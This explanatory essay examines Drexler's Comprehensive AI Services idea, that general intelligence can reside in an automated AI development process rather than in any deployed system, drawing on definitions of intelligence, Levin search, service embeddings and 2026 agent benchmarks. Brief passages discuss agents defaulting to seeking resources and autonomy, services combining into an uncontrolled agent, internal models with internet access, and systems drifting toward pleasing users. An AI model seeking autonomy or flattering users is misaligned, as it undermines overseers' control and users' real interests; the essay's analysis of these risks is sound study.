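# General intelligence as a property of the AI development process rather than of any deployed system

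## What does it mean to say that general intelligence lies in the development process?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a single machine that can do any intellectual work a person can do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that the generality could instead lie in the research and development that produces AI systems, once AI has automated most of that work. An organisation or industry with such a process could meet any request for an AI system by building one to fit, so none of the systems it delivered would have to be general. Drexler called this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

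Suppose a quarry operator wants a program that uses the sound of a conveyor belt's bearings to give a week's warning before one fails. No existing program can do this for that machine, so the operator goes to a firm that develops AI systems. An engineer there, or a program doing an engineer's work, clarifies the request by asking how many false alarms a month the quarry can tolerate and what a missed failure costs. Other people and programs collect recordings, choose a kind of model, train it, and test it on bearings that weren't used in training. The finished detector takes in sound and outputs a probability. It can't translate a letter or build another detector. After delivery, the firm monitors its performance and supplies upgrades.

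The detector isn't general, but the same firm could next build a program that counts salmon in a river, then one that checks bridge designs, and so on, with no fixed list of tasks. Drexler identifies general intelligence with this open-ended ability to build new systems.

### The claim

Drexler takes "general" to require the ability to develop new capabilities and so to perform new tasks. A person changes when they acquire an ability, but a computer system can develop a capability without changing, by building another system that has it. The argument depends on distinguishing the ability to learn a task from the ability to do it. He concludes that general AI can be "an open-ended service able to provide new AI services".

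A service here is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for some task, with bounded resources and in bounded time. This wording comes from *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), AI safety researcher Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report. Drexler often uses "service" for the work done for a client, which may be a person or another program. The development process is all the work, human and automated, that turns a request into a tested system. A product is what this process produces for use, such as the quarry's detector.

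Separating the product from the process that develops it has practical advantages. The detector doesn't have to include the machinery for building detectors, and the firm can use far more computing power to develop it than the quarry uses to run it. If a hundred quarries run copies, recordings from all of them can go into the next version. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, where a central development effort can draw on millions of miles of driving a day. If a product stays fixed between upgrades, engineers can also test it properly before anyone relies on it.

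Drexler's argument for expecting such a process starts from the hypothesis that advances in AI will allow people to automate all human tasks, bit by bit. The parts of AI research and development that people still do by hand are human tasks, so AI will come to automate those as well, and each gain will speed up the next. The argument is valid, but it depends entirely on the hypothesis. The evidence available to him was promising but fairly narrow. It consisted of programs that searched for better network designs, training algorithms and hyperparameters (the settings a developer fixes before training starts), and people still had to define what those programs searched through. The argument also leaves open whether the parts of the automated process would be narrow or broad.

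This creates a regress, since something must also build the service that builds services. Drexler replies that developers of services also provide a service, so other developers can build and improve them. He calls the regress "loopy, not infinite". The loop starts with human engineers and the tools they already use.

Drexler writes that he intends the "C" in CAIS, for "comprehensive", to be equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that anyone who thinks an AGI could offer services beyond the scope of CAIS has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, for instance as infeasible or incoherent. Part of the claim is therefore true by stipulation, because services that are comprehensive in this sense cover whatever an AGI would cover. The claim that anyone can build a process with that reach could still be false.

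Drexler uses the phrase "asymptotically comprehensive" to mean a range of services that keeps widening and a level of skill that keeps rising, towards an arbitrary limit. He explained this in a 2018 London talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, when a listener asked about the phrase, and he admitted to abusing the term. At any given time, then, no existing service will cover some requests, such as the quarry's. The generality lies in being able to develop the missing service, which takes data, computing and waiting time for the first customer.

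### The picture Drexler argues against

In 1966 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explored the dangers of that prospect. By the time Drexler was writing, many people who worked on AI safety pictured AGI as a single agent, competent in every domain, that pursues open-ended goals of its own and improves itself.

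Drexler grants that an intelligence explosion could happen but disputes where the improvement would take place. Either way, AI development involves working out what people want, then designing, testing and upgrading a system. In the agent picture, one opaque system does all of this, and it contains both the machinery for developing abilities and the abilities that result. Under CAIS, the same functions belong to separate components that engineers can inspect, and the systems that do the developing are distinct from the products. His slides for a workshop in Puerto Rico, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), compare the two models. An agent's default goals are resources and autonomy, while a service's default goal is to complete its task. The agent takes off abruptly and on its own, whereas progress through services is "managed, potentially swift", so CAIS doesn't forecast slow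 progress.

He thinks the agent picture is appealing because it looks simpler than it is. A machine that "improves itself" must contain something that does all the work of an automated research and development organisation. He also argues that putting that work inside a single autonomous agent adds a requirement and brings no benefit. The first point seems right. Wei Dai, a commenter on Shah's summary, questioned the second by asking why the integration should be hard. Someone could connect a service that makes plans to a service that carries them out, and connect both to the internet. If that is enough to make an AGI agent, the extra requirement is small, and agents might appear almost as soon as good services do.

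The products that CAIS would supply include bounded agents. Drexler told his London audience that he would call a system an agent if it is best thought of as directed toward goals, and if it plans and interacts with the world. A self-driving car is an agent by this definition, and it also counts as a service because its task ends with the trip. CAIS is an alternative only to the unbounded kind of agent that is competent at everything.

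A critic might still call the whole collection of services a single agent. Drexler replies, first, that a group of agents that each consistently pursue their own goal need not behave as though the group had a single goal. Game theory has many cases where such groups produce results that none of the members wanted. Second, a client can consult competing services or have one criticise another's proposals, which is impossible with a single agent. These replies show that a collection of services doesn't have to act as one agent, but not that it never will, and Drexler lists unintended agent-like behaviour among services as a risk that needs further study.

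### Where the report came from

Drexler wrote the material as a series of Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among people working on AI safety. Wei Dai recalled in a comment on Shah's summary that a draft had circulated semi-privately. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Drexler and Bostrom both worked, published the collection as a technical report of about 210 pages in January 2019.

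This history matters to anyone quoting the work. Its sections overlap, and Drexler apologises in the preface for having made only a modest effort to harmonise the terminology, so the same claim can appear in stronger and weaker forms. He had also grown wary of established terms. He explained in London that he avoided "AGI" because people use it to mean an AGI agent, and he wanted a name for the generality without the agent.

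OpenAI published GPT-2, an early large language model, in February 2019, one month after the report came out. Its successors are general-purpose models, each of which can do many unrelated tasks when a user prompts it. Drexler's usual examples were translation, face recognition, speech transcription and the game of Go, where developers had typically trained a separate system for each job. His account allowed for systems with broad knowledge. A good translator of chemistry books needs to know chemistry, and Drexler imagined translation systems with superhuman knowledge of the world that did nothing except translate. A product that will also write code and plan a holiday on request is harder to fit into his account, and it is fair to ask whether such products make it obsolete. Drexler has still kept to the central idea. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* calls intelligence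 "a resource, not an entity" and describes AI as an expanding capacity to design, develop and deploy complex systems.

### Three claims in one

Drexler begins his introduction by promising services that deliver the value of general-purpose AI while avoiding the risks of self-modifying agents. This promise combines at least three separate claims.

One claim is that a process counts as a general intelligence if it can produce a system for any task. No experiment could settle this, because it depends on what people want "general intelligence" to mean, and on whether the quarry's supplier has it or only does something useful that resembles it.

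Another claim, about engineering, is that people could build such a process without putting a general system anywhere inside it. Drexler's text supports a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the process can supply systems for a fully general range of tasks without using a fully general *agent*. In the stronger one, research and development divides into loosely coupled technical tasks, none of which requires universal competence. A development process that sent every request through one very broad language model, which answered questions and pursued no goals of its own, would satisfy the weaker version. It would leave the stronger one in doubt, and only evidence about how real development systems work could settle whether it holds.

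The last claim is that this arrangement would be safer than building an AGI agent. Drexler still devotes a section to the risks of services, including that they could empower bad actors, enable addictive applications and help someone build a dangerous agent.

Some people accept only some of these claims. Shah agreed that the services taken together would be generally intelligent, and he expected them to arrive before any unified agent. But he also expected a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one, because in deep learning a single system trained end to end has tended to outperform a hand-designed structure. He was questioning whether the services would stay competitive, which doesn't affect the definition. Wei Dai's worry about an agent assembled from services is about safety, and it would apply even if every service were narrow.

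In his slides, Drexler calls CAIS "mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive". He argues that AI already advances through research and development, that developers are automating more and more of that work, and that the resulting systems perform tasks for clients. He also recommends that developers keep to this pattern because it is safer. Drexler considers the match fortunate, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what they were already doing. If companies rush to build AGI agents, the description will have failed, but the advice might be better than ever. Drexler thought it likely that someone would build AGI unless others actively prevented it.

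### Two meanings of "deployed"

In short, the claim is that AI as a whole can be general while no deployed system is. "Deployed" can mean that a developer has released a system to customers, or just that the system is running and doing work anywhere. The quarry's detector is deployed in both senses. A model that an AI company runs to write its own training code, and never releases, is deployed only in the second sense. Running a system only within the developer's own organisation is usually called internal use.

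The claim is easy to satisfy if "deployed" means released, because a company could keep a model, however general, on its own machines, use it to build narrow products such as bearing detectors and salmon counters, and truthfully report that it had deployed nothing general. If "deployed" means running, the claim also covers every system running inside the development process, which makes it the strong version of the engineering claim.

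Drexler's own usage is closer to release. He separates basic research, which he thinks could run fast and with little human guidance, from deployed applications, which need careful management and "stand outside the inner loop" of improvement. But the boundary depends more on how a system is used than on what kind of system it is, because he also counts an automated builder of AI systems as a product of research and development. A program that designs neural networks can therefore be a finished product and later become part of the development process.

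He worries less about the inner loop because its outputs, such as better algorithms and training methods, need not affect the world directly. By that reasoning, how much to worry depends on whether the systems inside the loop are cut off from the world, not on whether anyone has bought them. An unreleased model isn't cut off if it has access to the internet and to its developer's code.

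## Is the ability to build competent systems the same thing as general intelligence?

Drexler begins his case for calling a development process generally intelligent by objecting to how people define intelligence. Good defined his ultraintelligent machine by what it could do, and Bostrom defined superintelligence in much the same way. But people call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, even if she can't do much yet, and call an expert intelligent because of what he can do, whether or not he is still learning.

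In people the two abilities are so entangled that it takes a thought experiment to separate them. Drexler imagines an expert whom a drug has left unable to form long-term memories. She can still produce brilliant solutions, and we would still recognise her as intelligent. In AI the separation is ordinary practice, because developers train a system and then release a fixed version of it. Some train a program by giving it a numerical reward for good moves, but the finished program goes on making good moves when nobody is rewarding it. Drexler sets out the contrast in a table, which runs roughly like this:

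| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Performing and learning | Happen together | Can be separated |
| Experience | One person's, in sequence | Pooled from many copies, in parallel |
| Learning from experience | Built in | Optional |
| Passing on knowledge | Teaching and study | Download |

He then moves from learning to general intelligence. Written out in full, the argument has four premises.

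1. Learning capacity and competence are different abilities, and a system can have one without the other.
2. General intelligence is an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities.
3. A computer system can develop a capability by building another system that has it, without changing itself.
4. An automated development process could build a system for any task a client brought to it.

It follows that such a process could be generally intelligent even if each system it built could do only one thing.

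Premise 4 is a prediction about engineering, so no definition can settle it. Premise 2 is the most doubtful of the others. Drexler writes that general intelligence *requires* an open-ended ability to develop capabilities, but in the heading above that text he calls the two *equivalent*. The argument needs them to be equivalent, because a system could have an ability that general intelligence requires and still not be generally intelligent, just as a person can have good eyesight and be unable to drive.

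### Learning and competence

The quarry's detector is enough to establish premise 1, since it recognises failing bearings without learning anything. Torres Montoya (2020), in *Computational principles of intelligence*, describes trained neural networks in general this way, saying that they do their intelligent processing during training and, once in use, imitate what they did with similar inputs.

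Some products can adapt to unfamiliar problems while they run. François Chollet, an AI researcher, devised a test of this called ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. In a remark quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, Chollet calls the test very basic but says that a system that passes it shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning something beyond memorised skill. Such adaptation is compatible with Drexler's table, where learning is optional for AI systems, but nobody can assume that a system has stopped learning just because it has left the development process.

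The distinction also depends on the task. Drexler points out that the ability to learn is itself a capability. A firm could use the same excellent methods for ten years without learning anything new about its trade, and still build a new kind of detector every week. Its ability to learn new tasks, such as detecting bearings or salmon, is its competence at engineering. So a development process doesn't need to grow and change as a child does, provided it is already good at building systems.

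### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) comes close to formalising premise 2. It defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, and its formal model has the same division of labour as Drexler's. A task presents a series of situations, and the "intelligent system" generates a "skill program" that responds to them. During training, the system receives feedback on how the skill program performed and can replace it with a better one. After training, the last skill program is evaluated without the intelligent system's involvement. In the quarry example, the supplier is the intelligent system and the detector is the skill program.

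The score for intelligence goes to the system that generated the program. With some of the weights left out, the score for one task is

skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks. Chollet defines the terms by the lengths of computer programs. Take the shortest program that does the task to the required standard. *Priors* are the share of the information in that program which the system already had before training. *Experience* is the relevant information it picked up during training. *Generalisation difficulty* is the share still missing from the shortest program that does best on the training situations. It is zero when whatever worked in training also works in the evaluation, and it rises as the evaluation calls for something new.

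Chollet warns against confusing the process of intelligence with the artefact it produces. Researchers show intelligence when they write a chess program, and the program is the artefact. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a more general ability because we know she had to learn the game. We can't infer the same about a program that somebody built to play it.

Chollet and Drexler both locate intelligence in the development process, but they would grade it differently. ARC Prize, which runs competitions based on Chollet's puzzles, explains that developers with unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can "buy" skill for a system, which hides how well the system itself generalises. Drexler considers the ability to pool data a great strength of central development, whereas Chollet's formula puts that data in the denominator. If two firms build equally good detectors under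 the same conditions, and one needs twice as much prior knowledge and experience combined, that firm gets half the score. A process could therefore supply a competent system for every task and still rate as a poor learner because it needed a huge amount of data each time.

Requiring efficiency may make the definition of intelligence too strict. In *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker doubts whether the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, though he accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is one manifestation of it.

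That is enough to make Chollet's account useful here, because Drexler cares more about which tasks a process can eventually cover than about how little data it needs.

### Intelligence as performance

An older definition measures results and ignores how a system came by its skill. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with the total reward capped at 1. The score of an agent π is

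Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the environment's complexity, which is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 30 more bits to describe counts about a billion times less.

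Specialized systems do badly on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, scores very low because it gets no reward outside chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. They add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, whereas Deep Blue would be useless "without significant human intervention".

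That qualification matters for Drexler's claim. Deep Blue and the engineers who could rebuild it form a small development process, which would cope with new rules. The formula doesn't limit what happens inside an agent, so it can be applied to the machine alone or to the machine and its builders, with very different scores. By this definition, a development process can be highly intelligent if it and the products it builds count as one system, but whoever applies the formula decides whether they do.

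How the formula weights environments also matters. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, to justify the formula. This has practical consequences for a development process because clients want complicated things, such as bearing detectors and bridge checks, while the formula gives most of its weight to very simple artificial worlds. A process could meet every human need and still score lower for neglecting those worlds.

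Adding up performance also hides the difference between doing many things and doing hard things. In 2021, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues separated the two by plotting how often a system succeeds at each level of difficulty. The area under the curve is the system's *capability*, in a narrower sense than Drexler's. Its *generality* is high if it succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. One system solves every task up to level 5 and none above, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both have a capability of 5, but the first has the highest possible generality and the second has a generality of 0.2.

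The team found that high capability does not always come with high generality. Among 496 people who solved mazes, the correlation between the two was 0.03. On a test of letter sequences, two programs built around arithmetic progressions reached high capability but were less general than most people, because they solved hard sequences of one kind and missed easy ones of other kinds. In an image-recognition test, the correlation was 0.92, though the team thought the experiment's design might have caused it.

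These tests measured finished skills, and the team left the ability to learn new ones to future work. The distinction between generality and capability still applies to a development process, since one that could fulfill every simple request but no difficult ones would be general without being very capable. Drexler's comprehensive services need both, because he means them to cover whatever an AGI could do.

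### The product and its makers

An obvious objection to premise 3 is that you can build or train something to do a task without being able to do the task yourself. A car factory can't drive, and a swimming coach may be a slow swimmer. On this view, a builder that can produce a detector may still lack the detector's ability.

Drexler thinks the closed human skull misleads us into treating learning to program as a different kind of thing from programming a machine. He sees no need for that distinction in computing. The objection does show that building a competent system doesn't make the builder competent at the same task. Someone who writes a program that beats her at chess is no better at chess than before. But writing it took intelligence, and premise 3 requires only that. A car factory is different because it repeats a design that somebody else worked out.

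In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to criticize the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The number of conversations that anyone could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Block imagines that programmers store every one in which at least one party talks sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It does the same after each reply. The machine will respond sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block writes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because even a clever pun it makes is one that a programmer thought of.

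Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but the grandmasters thought of them.

This seems to support Drexler, since the competence is in the product and the intelligence is in the makers, though Block doesn't extend the verdict to every machine. If people equipped a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he says, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. The quarry's detector falls between these two kinds of machine. It isn't repeating anyone's answer, because nobody at the firm thought of its response to a particular squeal, but it no longer learns either.

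The same test applies to the development process. Suppose a firm meets each request by searching a vast catalogue of finished systems that its engineers prepared in advance. The firm works like Block's machine, except that it looks up whole programs instead of sentences. Its catalogue might cover every request that ever arrived, but the firm would have the open-ended ability in premise 2 only if it could work out how to build a system that wasn't in the catalogue.

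One of several replies to Block is to accept the consequence, as Legg and Hutter do. They count a machine as intelligent if it succeeds across a huge range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table. On their view, the catalogue firm would be intelligent if its catalogue were good enough.

Another reply is that nobody could build the table. Block himself roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10^1500 ways, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what "intelligence" means. That seems right as philosophy, but the estimate is still reassuring for anyone judging a real system, because one that handles a wide enough range of new situations can't be doing it from a table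 of stored answers.

A defender of the Turing test could also amend the definition, so that intelligence means giving sensible responses *without* a search that grows exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it adds a condition on what happens inside the machine. He adds that if the machine need only postpone the exponential growth for long enough, some version of his table might qualify, and if it must avoid that growth altogether, human beings might not. Drexler can accept the concession, since his account is about how abilities come to exist, but the exponential growth is harder for him to dismiss.

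### A search that can find any solver

In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a very short procedure that has the open-ended ability in premise 2, at least for problems whose answers are quick to check. Factoring a large number is one such problem, because anyone can check the answer by multiplying. Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* that the procedure runs every possible program in parallel. A program that is *l* bits long gets 2^(−l) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves its share. The procedure checks each answer a program prints and stops at the first correct one.

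Suppose a program *p*, which is *l* bits long, solves the problem in time *t*, including the check. Since *p* gets 1/2^l of the computing time, the whole search takes at most 2^l × *t*. If *t* is 1 millisecond and *p* is 20 bits long (less than three characters of ordinary text), that limit is about 17 minutes. It rises to about 35 years at 40 bits and about 37 million years at 60 bits.

Levin's search fits Drexler's picture. It is general, the program it finds can be as narrow as you like, and the search itself doesn't change while finding it. It is also a counterexample to premise 2 as Drexler words it. If an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities were enough for general intelligence, computer scientists would have had general intelligence since 1973, in a procedure that can be described in a paragraph. Hardly anyone would say they have, and the obvious reason is the 35 years.

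A better algorithm doesn't remove the difficulty. Hutter constructs one that solves any well-defined problem within about five times the running time of the fastest program that provably solves it, plus some extra terms. One of those terms is a fixed amount of time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof, and he admits that his bounds on such terms are tremendous. He also says the result doesn't help with poorly specified problems. The quarry's request was poorly specified until somebody asked how many false alarms the operator could tolerate.

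Knowing where to look makes a search usable. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) points out that Levin's method doesn't use experience with earlier problems to speed up later ones. The paper also defines an ideal searcher that starts with an estimate of each candidate program's chance of solving the problem and limits the time it spends on each candidate accordingly. Levin's search in effect gives a 40-bit program a chance of one in a trillion. If experience with similar problems raised that to one in a million, the search would take 17 minutes instead of 35 years.

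Premise 2 should therefore require a service to finish soon enough for a client to find it worth paying for. Bounded time is not enough, because 35 years is also a bound. With this condition, the premise is reasonable, and general intelligence becomes a matter of degree that depends largely on the knowledge already available to the process. Whether a single component would have to hold all that knowledge is a separate engineering question.

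### Organisations and slow answers

A large hospital can treat almost any illness, though no single doctor in it could. This is weaker evidence than it seems that a whole can be general when none of its parts is, because each doctor is a person who could have learned another specialty. The same is true of the engineers at the quarry's supplier, so it is no surprise to call the supplier generally intelligent while it employs them. Drexler's claim becomes interesting only as automation replaces them.

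Putting many narrow systems together is not enough either. Legg and Hutter imagine a computer that is only a collection of algorithms for the usual questions in intelligence tests, such as number sequences and verbal analogies. It might earn a respectable IQ and be nearly useless at anything else. Unlike Levin's search, the collection has no way to add to itself. Levin's search also has a wider range than any program it tries, although the machine that runs those programs must be able to run any program.

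The last objection is that a process that takes three weeks to answer a question is perhaps too slow to be called "intelligent". Several definitions that Legg and Hutter collected mention time. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wanted appropriate behaviour "within some limits of speed and complexity". Legg and Hutter leave such limits out of their own definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person for having a smaller brain.

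Delay matters separately from overall efficiency. A medical student takes years to become a surgeon, and nobody thinks her unintelligent for it, but she can't help a patient who is bleeding now unless she has already trained. Similarly, building a system on demand takes time, so when a task can't wait, a development process can handle it only if it has already built something suitable. A slow process can therefore still be intelligent, but it is less general than a fast one.

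## How would the process turn a new request into a working system?

A development process is useful only if it can turn a client's request into a working system within the time the client is willing to wait. Drexler expects AI research to keep its current structure as specialised tools gradually take over its tasks. The tasks he lists are modelling human concerns, interpreting requests, suggesting designs, asking for clarification, developing and testing systems, monitoring them in use, assessing users' feedback, and upgrading the systems.

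### From request to product

The quarry's request might start as "warn us before a bearing goes". It doesn't mention that a stopped conveyor costs money, or that a crew will switch off an alarm that rings whenever a truck passes, but a developer has to know both. Drexler suggests that software could get this background from predictive models of human approval. News, fiction, law and advice columns record what people did and what others thought of it, so a model could learn from them which outcomes a client would probably object to. Its predictions would only be a first guess, and he expects asking a person will often be an economical way to improve on them.

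Next, somebody has to define the function. The definition needs an input, an output and a pass mark, such as catching 95 of every 100 failures with at most two false alarms a month. Every later step is based on this definition, so a mistake here can do more damage than a mistake in the code. For example, if nobody mentions rain, the developer could deliver a detector that passes every test but doesn't work in a storm.

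The developer then chooses components and data. It could adapt a model that already recognises sounds, train a small one from scratch, or recommend using a thermometer instead. Each design needs different data, and because failures are rare, finding enough recordings of failing bearings may take longer than training. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known cases. If the system tests poorly, the developer returns to the data, the design or the definition.

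After release, the firm compares the detector's warnings with what happened to the bearings. If crews report false alarms in wet weather, the firm adds recordings of rain, trains a new version, and tests it before replacing the old one. Drexler sensibly lists upgrading and testing as a single item, since the old test results don't apply to a new version.

The early steps need a wide understanding of people and quarries, and whether a general system has to handle them is a separate question.

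### Keeping development apart from use

Pooling recordings, as Drexler recommends, would give a developer many more failures to learn from. Suppose a bearing fails twice a year at each quarry. A detector that learned only from its own quarry would get 20 failures in ten years. A developer with recordings from a hundred quarries would get 200 in one year, and every detector would benefit at the next upgrade. Adding detectors that each learn alone doesn't help, because each still gets only two failures a year.

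Central development also spreads the cost. If training the detector costs $200,000 and a hundred quarries share it, each pays $2,000. But this advantage is smallest for unusual requests, which matter most to the claim of generality. A client who wants something nobody else wants must pay the full cost and can't draw on other people's recordings.

The argument from testing is stronger. Suppose a fixed detector runs for 3,000 hours in a test without a false alarm. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, the firm can then be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below one per 1,000 hours (three divided by the length of the test). That holds only for the version tested, under conditions like those of the test. A detector that rewrites itself every night will differ from the tested version by the end of the week, so nobody can say whether the result still applies to it.

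Drexler adds that the separation can protect a system from perverse feedback. A program that learned continually from its users' approval might drift towards pleasing them instead of serving them. The developer will probably still train the next version on users' reactions, but separation slows this loop and gives engineers a chance to inspect the changes before release.

### Finding the nearest service

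A process that has already built thousands of services should build a new one only when no existing service will do. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region, or tile, and a request goes to a service whose tile contains it.

The picture has a practical basis in embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, such as a photograph, a sentence or a product in a shop. A neural network learns to assign the numbers so that similar things get similar lists, usually with tens to thousands of numbers in each. A common measure of how close two lists *a* and *b* are is their cosine similarity:

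cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose three numbers record how much a task involves sound, pictures and machinery. The firm has three services when the quarry's request arrives.

| | Sound | Pictures | Machinery | Similarity to the request |
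|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Request: hear a failing bearing** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Transcribe speech | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Count salmon on video | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Find cracks in photographs of gears | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0.64 |

The gear inspector's similarity to the request is (3×0 + 0×3 + 4×4) ÷ (5 × 5) = 16 ÷ 25 = 0.64. If the firm gives a request to a service only when the similarity is at least 0.9, no service qualifies, and the request falls in a gap. A request to find cracks in photographs of conveyor rollers, at (0, 4, 4), would score 0.99 against the gear inspector, so the firm would give it to that service.

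With only three numbers, as in this toy embedding, unrelated tasks often get a high score by accident. In a real embedding with a thousand numbers, the similarity of two random directions is nearly always within about 0.06 of zero, so 0.64 would be a striking match. The numbers would also be learned instead of chosen by hand. Drexler suggests training the representations of tasks and services together, so that the distance between a task and a service predicts how well the service will perform. The numbers would have to capture the kind of task, its subject, the output wanted, and conditions such as speed or safety. He also allows for several separate spaces, and for selection criteria that distance doesn't capture well.

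Looking up neighbours is fast enough. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds on one processor, and the online retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products across billions of items and customers. This is good evidence that a directory of services could work at scale, but weaker evidence that it would choose well. A retailer can learn from an enormous record of purchases and loses little from a bad recommendation. For services, the useful record is how well each one performed on each task, and that record is thinnest around a gap, where few services have attempted the tasks.

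### Filling a gap

When no existing service is close enough to the request, Drexler's first fallback is metalearning. Developers train a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from relatively little data. Drexler calls such a system a "broad but high-latency tile" because it covers far more tasks than any one product, but the first client has to supply data and wait for training.

The metalearning systems occupy a parallel space behind the ordinary services. Suppose one of them builds sound classifiers from a few hundred labelled recordings. Its coordinates are (1, 0, 0), the same as the speech transcriber's, but it covers every request with a similarity of 0.5 or more. The bearing request scores 0.6, so this system can handle it. Some hours later, it has built a new service at (3, 0, 4), and the next quarry to request a detector gets one immediately.

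An existing service that nearly fits the request can also save work, because the developer can retrain its network, which is called fine-tuning. In the example, the gear inspector scores slightly higher than the speech transcriber, but the transcriber is surely the better starting point because it already handles sound. How near a service is therefore depends on whether the client wants to use it or the developer wants to retrain it, so one set of distances may not work for both.

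Drexler places an even broader and more resource-intensive layer of AI research and development systems behind the metalearning systems. These would search through network designs, training algorithms and data sets, and could fill gaps in either of the layers in front of them. He expects them to delegate this work, with one service recommending a design, another selecting an algorithm, and so on.

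The arrangement helps express in engineering terms the idea that general intelligence has to be fast enough to be useful. Levin's search could serve as a last layer that covers every problem with a checkable answer, but a request that reached it might wait for millions of years. The layers in front are therefore worth having only if they handle nearly every request. How many they would handle was an open question in 2019, when automated search worked within limits that people had set. The closest thing to the two back layers now is a language-model agent, a program in which a large language model writes code, runs it and uses the results to choose what to try next.

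### How well agents build models

OpenAI's MLE-bench measures how well agents do the middle steps of Drexler's list. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) describes the test as 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best model for a given dataset. The easiest would take a person under two hours and the hardest more than ten. An agent gets a competition's description and data, prepares the data, trains a model and submits its predictions. The original human leaderboard then shows whether the result would have earned a medal.

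Time and hardware limits vary between experiments. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) allowed 24 hours and two consumer graphics processors for each competition, after its system had gathered lessons from 407 other competitions. *MLExpert* (2026) used a subset of 22 competitions, with 12 hours on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre processor. Its three comparison models, all open and fairly small, won medals in 38%, 39% and 47% of attempts. When run inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the same models won medals in 42%, 47% and 36% of attempts respectively. The model that did best in the first setting did worst in Claude Code, so the software around a model can matter as much as the choice between similar models.

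*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents have reached medal level in up to 47% of competitions on the full set. That is a strong result against people who chose to compete. But a Kaggle competition comes with collected data and a chosen measure of success, and the quarry's request has neither.

Rank and colleagues' benchmark leaves more to the agent. The agent starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, and has to improve its score on one stated test, such as writing short Python functions. It gets ten hours on one H100 processor and internet access, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark pairs four small base models with seven tests, for 28 combinations. For comparison, the team used versions of the same models that the models' own developers had trained to follow instructions.

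In one run, the agent had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B model to write Python. Before the agent trained it, the model solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent found a public data set and wrote a filter to remove examples that resembled the test. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and was 38% complete when it hit a time limit after nearly six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again, found a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and reached a score of 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole job took 9 hours and 20 minutes, and the agent's language model cost $4.62 to run.

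In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2% over the 28 combinations, compared with 51.1% for the official versions. By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had reached 39.0% within the same time limit. The average gives more weight to tests where official training had gained fewer points.

| Target test | Untrained | Claude Opus 4.6, March | TrainExplorer, November | Official version |
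|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 1.5 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| School mathematics | 20.4 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Writing Python functions | 12.8 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
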